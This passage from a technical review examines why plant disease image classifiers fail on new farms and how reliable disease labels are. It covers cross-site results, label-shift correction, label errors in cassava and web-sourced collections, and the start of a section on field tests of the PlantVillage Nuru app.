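Choosing one of the three classes at random would score about 32 on this test set, so the three convolutional networks did no better than guessing. Because they had trained on all three classes, diseases missing from the training data cannot explain this result. It is the clearest evidence here that a change in appearance alone can make a classifier fail.

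Benabbas and colleagues' own scores cast doubt on their view that attention explains the transformers' better results. ViT-B/32 uses attention and has the same number of weights as ViT-B/16, but it scored 14 points lower. Swin-T, also a transformer, barely beat the best convolutional network. Chance also affects the scores. EfficientNet-B0's score ranged from 14.5 to 48.0 over five training runs, so a single run might have misled a developer.

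CLIP's lead over ViT-B/16 also depends on the measure. ViT-B/16 had the higher area under the ROC curve (AUC), at 0.87 to 0.89 against CLIP's 0.80. AUC measures how well a model ranks photos of one class above photos of the others, whatever cutoff is used to separate them. ViT-B/16 had apparently learned from PlantVillage to tell the diseases apart in field conditions, but its cutoffs were in the wrong places. One possible reason is that healthy leaves made up 7% of its training images but 28% of the test photos.

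### What a newer architecture buys

Zero-shot classification does much worse when the list of diseases is long. In the AgriPath test, with 65 classes and descriptions that mostly just named the crop and the disease, the larger CLIP model scored 14.3 and a similar model, SigLIP, scored 0.2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without extra training scored 10.6 when Mooraj and colleagues gave it all 65 classes, and 66.9 when they gave it four. Such a model could be useful in a tool that first narrows the list to the likely diseases of a known crop.

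With training, the newer models keep more of their accuracy in the field. When trained only on laboratory images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 24.6 on field images, compared with 4.3 for ResNet-50. This is probably because of the variety of images Qwen2.5-VL-7B had seen in pretraining. Its existing image features were good enough for the task. When Mooraj and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and trained only the language part, it scored 89.9 on the combined test set, almost the same as the 90.5 it reached when they adapted both.

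Adding field images to the training set improves accuracy far more than changing the model. It raises ResNet-50's field score from 4.3 to 69.9, and switching from there to Qwen2.5-VL-7B adds another 8.5 points. ConvNeXt-Tiny achieves about half of that second gain with 28 million weights, compared with Qwen's 8.7 billion. These differences between models are close to the variation caused by training settings. ConvNeXt-Tiny's field score ranged from 69.2 to 76.7 depending on the batch size and learning rate, and Mooraj and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. Models that write their answers also make a new kind of error, sometimes naming a disease that does not exist or returning nothing.

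ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network, had the highest field score in the comparison, reaching 78.8 after training on field images alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.4 after training on both laboratory and field images. Adding laboratory images to the field images lowered the field score by 2.5 to 4.2 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny, ResNet-50 and CLIP, but raised it for the three models that generate their answers as text. All of these scores are probably higher than the models would reach on a new farm, because the field photos in the test set come from the same collections as those in the training set.

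## Why a model trained on some farms fails on others

In the master's thesis *Evaluation and Investigation of an Automatic Plant Disease Diagnosis System* (Hosei University, Tokyo), Shibuya (2022) measured how well networks trained on photos from some farms work on photos from others. The photos show tomato, strawberry, cucumber and eggplant leaves from 24 sites in Japan. Shibuya gives the total as 221,842 images, although the counts for the four crops add up to 241,215. The labels are unusually reliable because specialists infected the plants on purpose.

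For each crop, Shibuya trained a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, on photos from some of the sites and tested it on two sets of new photos. One set was a tenth of the photos from the training sites, and the other came from sites that had supplied no training photos. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 as percentages, along with the average number of sites that supplied training photos for each class.

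| Crop | Classes | Training photos | Sites per class | Same sites: accuracy / macro-F1 | Other sites: accuracy / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 4 | 16,859 | 5.5 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 88.3 / 87.6 |
| Eggplant | 7 | 30,645 | 2.7 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 81.6 / 76.3 |
| Tomato | 10 | 38,648 | 3.2 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 84.1 / 65.2 |
| Cucumber | 10 | 82,845 | 2.7 | 98.8 / 98.2 | 61.7 / 45.3 |

On photos from the training sites, the networks scored as well as networks do on PlantVillage's laboratory images. On photos from other sites, they misdiagnosed 12% of the strawberry plants and 38% of the cucumber plants.

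*Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) reports the macro-F1 range from this work on other sites as 49.6 to 87.6, whereas the thesis gives 45.3 to 87.6. The 2025 figures probably come from a 2021 workshop paper by Shibuya and colleagues. *DDD* (Arima, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025), which uses an enlarged version of the collection, describes the sites as agricultural experiment stations. Conditions probably vary less among such stations than among smallholders' fields, so the loss in performance on real farms could be larger.

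The cucumber network had the most training photos and did worst, while the strawberry network had the fewest and did best. Strawberry was an easier task, with only four classes, but each class also came from at least five sites. Three of the ten cucumber classes came from a single site, including mosaic disease, which made up 24,209 of the 82,845 training photos. Thousands more photos from one site add little variety and may lead the network to recognize the site instead of the disease.

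The drop in performance also varies greatly between diseases. Nogami and colleagues trained a similar network on cucumber, tomato and eggplant photos from the same research programme and tested it on other fields. The network reached an F1 of 95.4 for powdery mildew on tomato but only 1.7 for bacterial spot on cucumber, although it had a similar number of training photos for each (4,490 and 4,362).

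### Removing the background and correcting the distance

Shibuya then tested two possible causes, starting with the background. A generative network, trained on 28,661 pairs of images from outside the test sites, isolated the leaf in each photo before diagnosis. Macro-F1 on other sites rose by 2.8 points for cucumber and 1.2 for tomato, but fell by 0.3 for eggplant and 2.6 for strawberry.

The second factor was the distance between the camera and the leaf. Partners who had tried the system in practice blamed it for many errors. Shibuya trained a detector to find the leaves in each photo, chose the one nearest the centre and cropped the picture around it. This raised macro-F1 by 2.6 points for cucumber and 1.2 for strawberry, the only two crops tested. Neither correction recovered more than about a tenth of the loss.

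Background removal had looked more promising in *AOP* (2019), a study of more than 50,000 cucumber photos, where the same kind of leaf extraction, combined with a brightness correction, raised accuracy on other farms by 12.2%. Shibuya suggests that the networks had learned the background in only some photos, so hiding it had a limited benefit. Nogami and colleagues add that the leaf itself carries traces of the site, which is the capture bias that Noyan described in PlantVillage.

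Shibuya concludes that the loss comes from many small differences, with no single main cause. If so, several corrections together might recover more of it than any one alone, but Shibuya did not test this.

### What differs between farms

According to Nogami and colleagues, photos from one field resemble each other in plant variety, background, framing, camera and the way symptoms appear. A classifier trained on a few fields can learn to use any of these similarities as a shortcut for identifying a disease.

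Some of the differences between farms are in the plants. Varieties of one crop can have leaves of different shapes and sizes, and *Embracing limited and imperfect training datasets* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with tomatoes. Old leaves turn yellow naturally, so a network trained on young plants may mistake age for disease. Drought, strong sun and lack of nutrients also discolour leaves, and a farm with poor soil may have many such plants. The peach leaf classifiers described below often confused this kind of stress with bacterial spot, even on photos from the same collection as their training images.

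Symptoms also change as a disease progresses. A fresh infection may show as a few pale specks and an old one as a large dead patch. Shibuya's collection included both early and typical symptoms, but most of the infections seen on a single visit to a farm are at a similar stage. If the training farms had late infections and the new farm has an early one, the network has to classify symptoms that were rare in its training images. The review *Multimodal Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Early Detection and Forecasting* also lists pathogen populations, climate and farm management among the things that vary between regions and seasons.

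Light and cameras matter for the same reason as in the laboratory. A greenhouse roof softens shadows that would be hard in an open field, and two phones can record the same green differently. Any one of these changes might be harmless alone, but a new farm usually brings several at once.

To study the classifier's errors at new sites, Arima and colleagues used a network to turn each photo into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each disease at those sites, and measured how close each average lay to the training photos of every disease. A disease at the new sites often lay close to a different one at the old sites, and the classifier tended to confuse those two. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agreement between closeness and actual errors was between 0.72 and 0.91 for the four crops with the best network trained on a different crop, and between 0.23 and 0.71 with a network that had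 never trained on plant disease photos. Developers cannot use this method to predict errors in advance, because calculating the averages requires diagnosed photos from the new sites.

### Splitting by farm

A split by farm puts all the photos from each farm in either the training set or the test set. The test score then estimates accuracy on farms that were not in the training data, which is what a farmer who downloads an app needs to know.

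A random split cannot estimate how well a model will do on new farms. It divides each farm's photos between the training and test sets, as it does with photos of the same leaf, so for nearly every test photo the training set contains others from the same farm. Shibuya's same-site results give an idea of what a developer who splits at random would report. The same-site score for cucumber was 98.2, and a developer could not have predicted from it that the score on other sites would be 45.3.

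Photos from one farm can end up in both the training and test sets even if researchers keep all photos of each leaf together, as careful users of PlantVillage do, or remove duplicates. Ahmed and Abbas split CropCop by "leakage groups", which keep copies of an image on the same side of the split. But their 109,107 images fall into 109,090 groups, so almost every group is a single photo and photos from one farm can still land on both sides.

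Holding out whole days is an intermediate step between a random split and holding out whole farms. Kang trained a ResNet-50 on 40,000 photos of mango, olive, passion fruit and other crops from a collection that covers 24 Korean farms. Its macro-F1 was 0.823 with a random split, 0.762 with days held out and 0.323 with farms held out. The last figure exaggerates the effect of a new farm, because 65% of those test photos showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that was absent from the training photos.

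Splitting training and test images by farm requires every disease to occur on several farms, and few collections were planned that way. When a disease was photographed at only one site, Nogami and colleagues held out a different season instead. This tests the model on new weather and new infections, but on a familiar site.

A test of how well a model works on new farms needs enough farms. Suppose a model is right on 90%, 85%, 70%, 55% and 50% of photos from five held-out farms, with 200 photos from each. Its average accuracy is 70%. Treating the 1,000 photos as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Treating the farms as the independent units gives about 22 points, which is a fairer guide to average accuracy on new farms. Taking more photos at the same five farms would barely reduce that margin.

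### A peach orchard and three rice collections

Two studies from 2026 tested the same kind of transfer on other crops. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained 14 convolutional networks on 1,366 peach leaves cropped from public photos and tested them on leaves from a commercial orchard in south-eastern Spain. Twelve of the 14 did worse on the orchard leaves, and the average loss in macro-F1 was 0.211, about a quarter of the original score.

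The ranking of the networks changed as well. The best network on the public photos fell from 0.849 to 0.548 in the orchard. EfficientNetB3, a smaller network, went from 0.806 to 0.811 and scored highest there. A developer who chose by score on the public photos would have picked the network that lost about a third of its score in the orchard.

The size of the loss is very uncertain because the orchard test used only about 37 leaves. The whole orchard collection had seven leaves damaged by chewing insects, so the test probably included one or two. If a class has only one test leaf, the prediction for that leaf can change macro-F1 across the four classes by 0.25, which is more than the average loss. All 14 networks were also tested on the same 37 leaves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had been tested on different leaves. The public scores covered six kinds of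 damage, but the orchard had only four of them. The public scores may also be too high, since several leaves came from each photo and the team seems to have split the leaves, not the photos, into training and test sets. The result is in the same direction as Shibuya's, but the figure of 0.211 could easily change with another orchard.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) used three image collections, all from Bangladesh, with a total of 5,419 images. Paul trained three convolutional networks on each collection and tested them on the other two, using only the classes that the training and test collections shared. Average macro-F1 was 0.719 when the networks were tested on the collection they were trained on and 0.436 when they were tested on a different one.

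The fall is worse than it looks from those figures, because on average the networks did no better than random guessing on a collection from elsewhere in the same country. Four of the six pairings shared only two classes and the other two shared three. With equally common classes, guessing would score about 0.5 on two classes and 0.33 on three, which averages 0.44 over the six pairings. DINOv2, a vision transformer that had learned its image features from a large unlabelled collection, did little better at 0.451. Cutting the leaf out of its background raised the networks' score by 0.066, but a gain of that size could be due to chance.

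Only two of Paul's six pairings of training and test collections use field images for both. According to Paul, the third collection, RiceLeafBD, was photographed in a studio against a white background, although its makers' title calls it a "real-field" dataset. The average of 0.436 therefore combines the loss between farms with the loss between laboratory and field. Networks trained on RiceLeafBD scored 0.37 on one of the field collections, while those trained on that field collection scored 0.60 on RiceLeafBD. Ferentinos had found the same asymmetry with PlantVillage. The two field collections were also hard to classify on their own, with scores of only 0.62 and 0.64 when training and test photos came from the same collection.

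### When the mix of diseases changes

A model can fail on a new farm even if the leaves look exactly as they did in training, because the mix of diseases is different. For example, a classifier that only separates sick plants from healthy ones might have a sensitivity (recall on sick plants) of 90% and a specificity (the share of healthy plants it labels healthy) of 95%. The table shows its results for 1,000 plants on two farms.

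| | Half the plants are sick | One plant in twenty is sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick plants | 500 | 50 |
| Sick plants flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy plants flagged | 25 | 47.5 |
| Share of flagged plants that are sick | 95% | 49% |

The classifier is equally good on both farms, but on the second, a farmer who sprays whenever the result is "sick" would waste about half the treatments. A "healthy" result is more reliable on the second farm, where it is right 99% of the time, compared with 90% on the first.

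Shifts of this size occur between Shibuya's sites. Grey mould made up 22% of the tomato training photos but 4% of the tomato photos from other sites, while powdery mildew made up 10% of the former and 30% of the latter. These shifts alone must cause some of the fall in macro-F1. For example, bacterial canker had 404 photos in the same-site test and 33 in the other-site test. A network that found 99% of the cankers and mislabelled 0.1% of other leaves as canker would have an F1 of 0.99 on the same-site test and 0.82 on the other-site test.

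The drop in accuracy from 98.8% to 61.7% for cucumber must come mostly from a change in how the leaves and photos look. Label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes, cannot explain it, because a network that recognises nearly every class almost perfectly stays accurate when the proportions change.

When only the mix has changed, developers can correct the confidences without training the network again. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, give the formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem. Let c_k be the network's confidence in class k, p_k the share of that class in the training photos and q_k its share on the new farm:

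```
new confidence in class k = c_k × (q_k / p_k) / sum over all classes j of [ c_j × (q_j / p_j) ]
```

Each confidence goes up or down with how common the class is on the farm relative to the training set, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. The tomato leaf from earlier had confidences of 86.7% for early blight, 11.7% for late blight and 1.6% for healthy. Suppose the training set had equal numbers of each. During a late blight outbreak, the shares on a farm might be 5% early blight, 70% late blight and 25% healthy. The ratios q_k / p_k are then 0.15, 2.1 and 0.75, which give new confidences of 34%, 63% and 3%, and the diagnosis changes from early blight to late blight.

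The formula holds only if photos of a given disease, such as late blight, vary in the same way and in the same proportions on the new farm as in the training set. Sipka and colleagues give an outbreak as an example where this assumption is reasonable, since a sudden rise in one disease does not by itself alter its symptoms.

It also needs the shares on the new farm. An extension officer's survey could supply them, or developers can estimate them from undiagnosed photos. The simplest method works backwards from how often the classifier gives each answer. If the share of sick plants is q, the classifier above flags 0.9q of all plants correctly and 0.05(1 − q) wrongly. If it flags 13.5% of the plants on a farm, then:

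```
0.135 = 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q), so q = (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10
```

With few photos, the method can return an impossible share. If the classifier flags only 2% of the plants, q comes out at −3.5%. Sipka and colleagues avoid this by considering only possible mixes and choosing the one that best explains the classifier's answers. Another method starts from the training shares, corrects every photo's confidences with the formula, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. In Sipka and colleagues' tests, the best of these methods raised accuracy by 3.4% on a plant species task and by 1.1% on a task with web images in the training set.

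The correction has less effect when the network is overconfident. If the network had given the tomato leaf 99.9% for early blight and 0.1% for late blight, correcting for the same outbreak would have lowered early blight only to 98.6%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Sipka and colleagues first calibrate the confidences, with a separate adjustment for each class.

On a farm with unfamiliar conditions, the correction can make predictions worse. Suppose that a tenth of the plants are sick but, because of dusty leaves, the classifier labels only 80% of the healthy plants as healthy instead of 95%. It then flags 27% of all plants, and the calculation above estimates that 26% are sick. The correction would therefore raise the classifier's confidence in disease on a farm where it already gives too many false alarms. This makes reweighting safer for following an outbreak across farms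 that resemble the training farms than for moving a model to a new region.

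## Where the disease labels come from and how often they are wrong

A classifier's accuracy is the share of photos for which its diagnosis matches the label someone attached. If a label is wrong, a correct diagnosis is counted as an error, and a classifier that has learned the same mistake is counted as correct. Labels come from sources ranging from specialists who infect plants on purpose to captions on web pages, and few collections come with a measured rate of labeling errors.

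### From deliberate infection to a web caption

Deliberately infecting a plant is the surest way to know which disease it has. For the photos that Shibuya used, specialists inoculated each plant or let insects infect it, then grew it in an isolated facility to keep out other diseases. Wrong labels should be rare, though Shibuya reports no check of the labels. The method needs a secure facility and trained staff for every disease, which limits how many places can take part. All the tomato training photos of late blight came from one site, as did all those of bacterial canker.

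A laboratory test can confirm which disease a naturally infected plant has. The usual test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies a chosen stretch of a pathogen's genetic material until there is enough to detect. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for cassava, in which staff dried and ground the leaves, extracted the genetic material with solvents, and ran it through 30 to 40 cycles of heating and cooling. The team notes that farming communities cannot run such tests themselves.

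PCR detects only the pathogens that match its primers, the short DNA strands that mark where copying starts. It also needs a cut-off. Mrisho's team counted a sample as positive for brown streak, a viral disease of cassava, if the signal appeared before copying cycle 36. A positive result shows that the virus is in the plant, but not that it caused the spots in the photo.

In most collections, experts label the images by eye, and they make mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which three experts labelled 999 wheat images and were right 85.9% of the time on average. Mrisho's team asked ten cassava experts to agree on a diagnosis for each of 170 leaf photos, and they could not agree on four. Researchers trained in cassava diseases, tested individually, matched the experts' consensus on 86% of the photos.

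Several independent opinions are better than one. If three experts are each right 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is:

```
0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.95
```

Having several experts vote on a label probably helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because experts who learned the same symptoms tend to confuse the same pairs of diseases. Voting also can't detect an infection that has no symptoms.

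Using one expert costs less than using several, but it gives no measure of how often experts disagree. For *FieldMaizeLeaf-8*, a collection of maize photos from Bangladesh, non-experts labelled the leaves in the field, and one plant pathologist then confirmed, corrected or rejected every label. Reviewing an existing label makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake.

Web captions cost almost nothing, and their accuracy depends on whoever wrote the page. Untrained volunteers are a poor substitute for experts on this task. On the same 170 cassava photos, researchers with no training in cassava diseases matched the consensus 21% of the time, trained farmers 23%, and untrained farmers 12%. Brown streak made up 69 of the photos, so answering "brown streak" every time would have scored 41%.

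### Cassava experts against a laboratory test

Mrisho and colleagues also checked experts' diagnoses, because experts had labelled the training photos for the phone app being tested. Two experts, each with at least three years' work on cassava viruses, inspected 75 plants of five varieties. They looked at one upper and one lower leaf per plant for signs of mosaic disease and brown streak. The laboratory then tested the same leaves by PCR.

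| | Experts yes, PCR yes | Experts no, PCR no | Experts no, PCR yes | Experts yes, PCR no | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 19 | 52 | 3 | 1 | 95% |
| Brown streak | 35 | 26 | 9 | 5 | 81% |

The agreement figures combine two kinds of error, which matter differently to a farmer. Taking PCR as the truth, sensitivity and specificity for brown streak are:

```
sensitivity = 35 / (35 + 9) = 35 / 44 = 80%
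specificity = 26 / (26 + 5) = 26 / 31 = 84%
```

The experts correctly identified 19 of 22 plants with mosaic disease (86% sensitivity) and 52 of 53 without it (98% specificity). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for brown streak sensitivity is wide, at about 66% to 89%. The experts might therefore miss between a ninth and a third of plants infected with brown streak.

The least reliable label in the table is "no brown streak". The experts gave it to 35 plants, and nine of those, or 26%, carried the virus. Most of these misses were latent infections, in which the virus is present but produces few or no symptoms. According to Mrisho and colleagues, many things affect whether brown streak shows on the leaves, including the variety, the plant's age, the temperature and the strain of virus. Farmers grow cassava from stem cuttings, which transmit the virus, so a farmer who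 takes cuttings from a plant wrongly labelled healthy can carry the disease into the next crop.

A photo of one leaf can miss symptoms elsewhere on the plant. In another part of the study, experts picked 50 plants in the field, 15 for each of three problems and five without symptoms, and the team photographed six leaves from each. When experts later judged the leaves on a screen, they recognised mosaic disease in every photo from a mosaic plant, but brown streak in only 74% of the photos from brown streak plants and green mite damage in 76% of those from mite-damaged plants. Many of the leaves had no symptoms, since brown streak shows mainly on lower leaves and mite damage on upper ones.

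Combining these two results gives a rough estimate. If experts notice brown streak on 80% of infected plants and recognise it in 74% of single-leaf photos from those plants, they would recognise it in about 59% of leaf photos from infected plants. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the two tests used different plants and the team deliberately included mild and unclear cases in the photo test.

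People who build an image collection must decide whether a label records the plant's diagnosis or the symptoms visible in the photo. If they give every leaf the plant's diagnosis, some photos labelled "brown streak" will show leaves that look healthy, even when the diagnosis is correct. The network can reduce its error on those photos only by using something else that correlates with the label, such as the lighting or the site. Reliable labels from PCR or deliberate infection can therefore encourage shortcuts unless someone also records whether symptoms are visible.

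### What a leaf photograph cannot settle

Some diseases look so alike that an expert needs more than a picture to tell them apart. In *PlantDoc*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) show tomato leaves with bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot as a pair they found hard to distinguish by eye. The treatments differ because a bacterium causes one and a fungus causes the other. Early and late blight of potato both make brown spots, and a young spot may lack both the rings typical of early blight and the irregular, water-soaked look of late blight.

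Nutrient deficiency can look like infection. Xu and colleagues show tomato leaves short of magnesium beside leaves with chlorosis virus, and the two are hard to tell apart. Eight of the 170 cassava photos in the Mrisho study showed mineral deficiency or a similar condition. A soil or tissue test could settle such cases, but nobody can run one on an existing photo.

*iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* (Mwebaze, Gebru and colleagues, 2019) reports that cassava plants in farmers' fields often have several diseases at once. Only eight photos in the Mrisho study showed co-infection, but it was involved in 37% of the trained researchers' misdiagnoses. In most of these mistakes, the leaf had both brown streak and mite damage, and the researcher named only one of them.

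Brown streak causes dead brown patches in the cassava root, which is the part people eat. Leaf symptoms can appear without root symptoms, so a "brown streak" label on a leaf photo does not show whether the harvest is affected, and checking requires digging up the plant.

Other labels name a symptom or a broad group rather than the cause, which is what the farmer needs to know. Of the 120 classes in CropCop, Ahmed and Abbas count 72 specific conditions, 39 healthy states and nine broad categories. The broad categories include "bean fungal disease" and a "nutrient deficiency" class that does not name the crop. A classifier can score perfectly on "nutrient deficiency" without identifying whether a plant lacks nitrogen or magnesium.

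### Two collections from the web

Singh and colleagues built PlantDoc by searching Google Images and Ecosia for the names of PlantVillage's 38 classes, which returned about 20,900 images. Four people selected images using the text on each web page, guidance from the American Phytopathological Society, and the colour, area and density of the diseased part. Two people checked every image. The team then dropped classes with fewer than 50 images, leaving 2,598 images in 27 classes. The work took about 300 hours, or seven minutes per image kept.

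The PlantDoc team acknowledges that some labels may be wrong because it lacked expertise in plant disease. It did not count the errors, and *Crop-saving with AI*, a review, repeats the criticism without giving a number. The four people who selected the pictures kept those that matched written descriptions. They would have tended to discard unusual cases, so diseases probably look more typical in PlantDoc than on farms.

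Singh and colleagues say they removed laboratory images from PlantDoc, but some remain, and *Automatic Plant Disease Detection Based on Tranvolution Detection Network With GAN Modules* also reports pictures with altered colours and screenshots of documents. Another version of PlantDoc contains 9,216 leaves cropped from the original photographs. Meta-Album, a benchmark that reuses this version, keeps only one leaf per original because several leaves in a class can come from the same photograph. Splitting the cropped leaves at random would put leaves from the same photograph in both the training and test sets, the same kind of leak that PlantVillage's repeated shots cause.

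Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a larger collection, PlantWild, in *Benchmarking In-the-Wild Multimodal Plant Disease Recognition and A Versatile Baseline*. They also used the Chinese search engine Baidu and searched in two languages. Five annotators cut more than 50,000 pictures down to 18,542 in 89 classes, comparing each with reference photos from the University of Minnesota's extension service. At least two people checked every label, and another expert settled disagreements.

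That procedure is stronger than PlantDoc's, but two people who compare a picture with the same reference photo can easily make the same mistake. The paper calls the checkers "annotators" in some places and "experts" in others, and Voxel51's *Dataset Card for PlantWild* notes that their qualifications are undisclosed. Across the original release and a later one, the card also counts 673 files whose names suggest they are copies. Experts refined the later release, which has 11,488 images in 115 disease classes. If the two releases share pictures, comparing the labels on those pictures would be an easy way to get a first estimate of how many labels the experts changed.

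*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a benchmark that draws its images from many existing datasets, reports error rates between 2.1% and 4.4% in its own annotations. These rates don't show how often the labels in the source datasets are wrong. Experts checked 5,000 images, and a model supplied the estimates for categories that the experts had not covered well enough.

### Cassava photos from Uganda

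The best-documented field labels come from Uganda, where Makerere University's AI laboratory worked with the government's National Crops Resources Research Institute. Owomugisha and Mwebaze, in *Machine Learning for Plant Disease Incidence and Severity Measurements from Leaf Images*, used 7,386 phone photos from a national survey. The institute's experts labelled each photo as healthy or as showing one of four problems (mosaic disease, brown streak, bacterial blight or green mite damage) and scored the severity. The paper describes visual scoring in the field as "erratic and very subjective" and reports that experts often disagree.

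It also reports that a simple classifier matched those labels 100% of the time. Perfect agreement with subjective labels is suspicious, because even a classifier that diagnosed every leaf correctly would disagree with the wrong labels. Owomugisha and Mwebaze looked for duplicates, found about 40, and concluded that their image features were very good. Their description of the method suggests another cause. They summarised each photo with a dictionary of visual patterns, and they say they trained a separate dictionary for each disease. If they encoded each photo with the dictionary for its own disease, the summary would have revealed the label to the classifier.

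The photos for the 2019 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, came from about 200 farmers across Uganda. The project gave the farmers an app and the same type of phone, and they sent in field photos over a year. They were not asking for a diagnosis. Experts labelled the main disease in each photo and any clear secondary one, with a severity score, but the contest released only the main disease. It had 9,436 labelled photos and 12,595 unlabelled ones, and the top three entries reached about 93% accuracy.

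When experts gave a photo different labels, Mwebaze and colleagues had it labelled again or left it out. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, since farmers presumably most need help with the photos that divide experts. The experts also worked from photos, so the limits that Mrisho's screen test measured apply here too. Neither relabelling photos nor leaving them out produced an error rate for the remaining labels.

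A second contest in 2020 and 2021 used 21,397 training photos of the same five classes. Saito (2021), a contestant, reports in *Noisy label 対抗記* that a great many labels were wrong, in the test set as well. The class abbreviated CGM is cassava green mite in the 2019 paper but "Cassava Green Mottle", a viral disease, in Saito's slides. A farmer would need to control the mite in the first case and remove infected plants in the second.

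Saito tried to remove the bad labels with cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It first trains models so that each photo gets a confidence for every class from a model that did not train on that photo. For each class, it averages the confidence in that class over the photos with that label. It then flags a photo if the model's confidence in a class other than the photo's label is above that other class's average.

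| Trained on | Score on held-out training photos | Score on the public test photos |
|---|---|---|
| All photos | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Photos that cleanlab did not flag | 92.1% | 89.1% |

The rise of 3.7 points in the middle column is misleading. Saito mentions some leakage, and if the held-out photos also excluded the flagged ones, the score would rise automatically, because the program flags photos whose labels differ from the models' predictions. On the public test photos, the cleaned model did slightly worse, by about 16 photos out of 4,650. That difference could be chance, but there are two plausible reasons why cleaning did not help. The test labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels, so a model scores higher by reproducing them. The program also discards correct labels on difficult photos. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*,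 a study of widely used test sets, human checkers found that only 54% of the flagged labels were wrong.

Wrong test labels also make it hard to tell which model is best. Saito finished 226th of 3,900 teams, and calculated that with two more correct answers in about 10,000 he would have placed 24 to 54 places higher. Contestants called the competition a lottery. The study of test sets found that label errors can even reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, the smaller network ResNet-18 beats ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabeled test photos rises by 6%.

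The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, most photos of each disease still teach the network the correct label, and the main effect is slower learning. If the labellers consistently call Septoria leaf spot "bacterial spot", the network will learn to do the same and will score well on any test set they labelled. A wheat rust contest provides an example of confusion between diseases. In a forum post called *Quality ground truth data* (2020), a contestant pointed out almost identical photos filed under both stem rust and leaf rust.

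### Building a collection with fewer wrong labels

Most of these problems take much less work to prevent during collection than to repair later. The following steps are based on what went wrong in the collections above.

1. Record the farm, date, phone, photographer and labeller for every photo, and how the labeller reached the diagnosis (deliberate infection, PCR, inspection of the plant, or the photo alone). Without these records nobody can split by farm or compare the error rates of different label sources.

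2. Write down what each label means before anyone starts, and have at least two people label each photo without seeing the other's answer. Keep every answer, including the ones that lose the vote, because the disagreements show which diseases people confuse. Ahmed and Abbas had people review 180 suspicious images in CropCop, but the surviving records do not show how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed.

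3. Remove duplicates before splitting the photos into training and test sets. Developers usually compute a hash, a short code that comes out the same for identical files and, with some methods, for nearly identical pictures. Mooraj and colleagues found in this way that under 6.5% of AgriPath's images overlapped across its splits, and then fixed the overlap. Exact matching is not enough, since 357 of the duplicate pairs that crossed CropCop's old splits were only near-copies. Duplicates are also a free check on the labels. Ahmed and Abbas confirmed 17 links between copies with different labels, and set aside 34 images whose conflict they could not resolve. That is a minimum for the number of errors, since people who copy a file normally copy its label too.

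4. Keep an "unknown" class and allow more than one disease per photo. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 scanned documents, sorts bad labels in a way that suits leaves as well. A label is "wrong" if a different one fits, "unknown" if no available label fits, and "mixed" if several do. A photo of an unlisted disease should go into the unknown class, because forcing it into the nearest known one teaches the network a false example.

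5. Check a random sample of the finished labels against a stronger source, such as PCR or a panel of experts. Checking only the photos that a model disputes will not give an error rate, since it misses every mistake that the model shares. If 15 of 300 random photos turn out to be wrong, the error rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. Researchers can use that figure later to correct an accuracy score.

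6. Never let one source supply a whole class. Each disease should come from several farms, and each farm should supply several diseases and healthy plants. This can conflict with the wish for the strongest labels, because few sites can infect plants safely, as Shibuya's single-site tomato diseases show. A practical compromise is to photograph naturally infected plants on many farms, have experts label all of them, and spend the PCR budget on the pairs of diseases that the experts confuse most.

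## What happened when phone tools were tested in African fields

PlantVillage Nuru is a free Android app that diagnoses cassava problems without an internet connection. It was trained on labels from the same cassava experts whose diagnoses Mrisho and colleagues checked against PCR, so those experts had an interest in the result. Penn State University developed the app with FAO, the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) and other partners, and released it on Google Play in June 2018. IITA reports that people have used it to monitor cassava diseases in 19 African countries. Few diagnosis apps for smallholders have field results published in as much detail.

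Nuru uses an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. The user points the phone at a leaf that looks unhealthy, and boxes appear around the leaflets, the finger-like parts of a cassava leaf. Once the user has inspected the plant, the app gives a single diagnosis and advice.

In Scientific American's *Protecting Cassava from Disease?*, the developers of an image recognition model reported that it was up to 98% accurate in the field.

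### The phone test of 2019

Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues tested an early version of their cassava disease model on a Samsung Galaxy S5 in a Tanzanian field (*A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, 2019). They had trained it on 2,415 photos from IITA's experimental plots in Bagamoyo, on the coast. Experts had picked the photos with the most severe symptoms, because the team wanted to know whether a network trained on severe cases would also detect milder ones.

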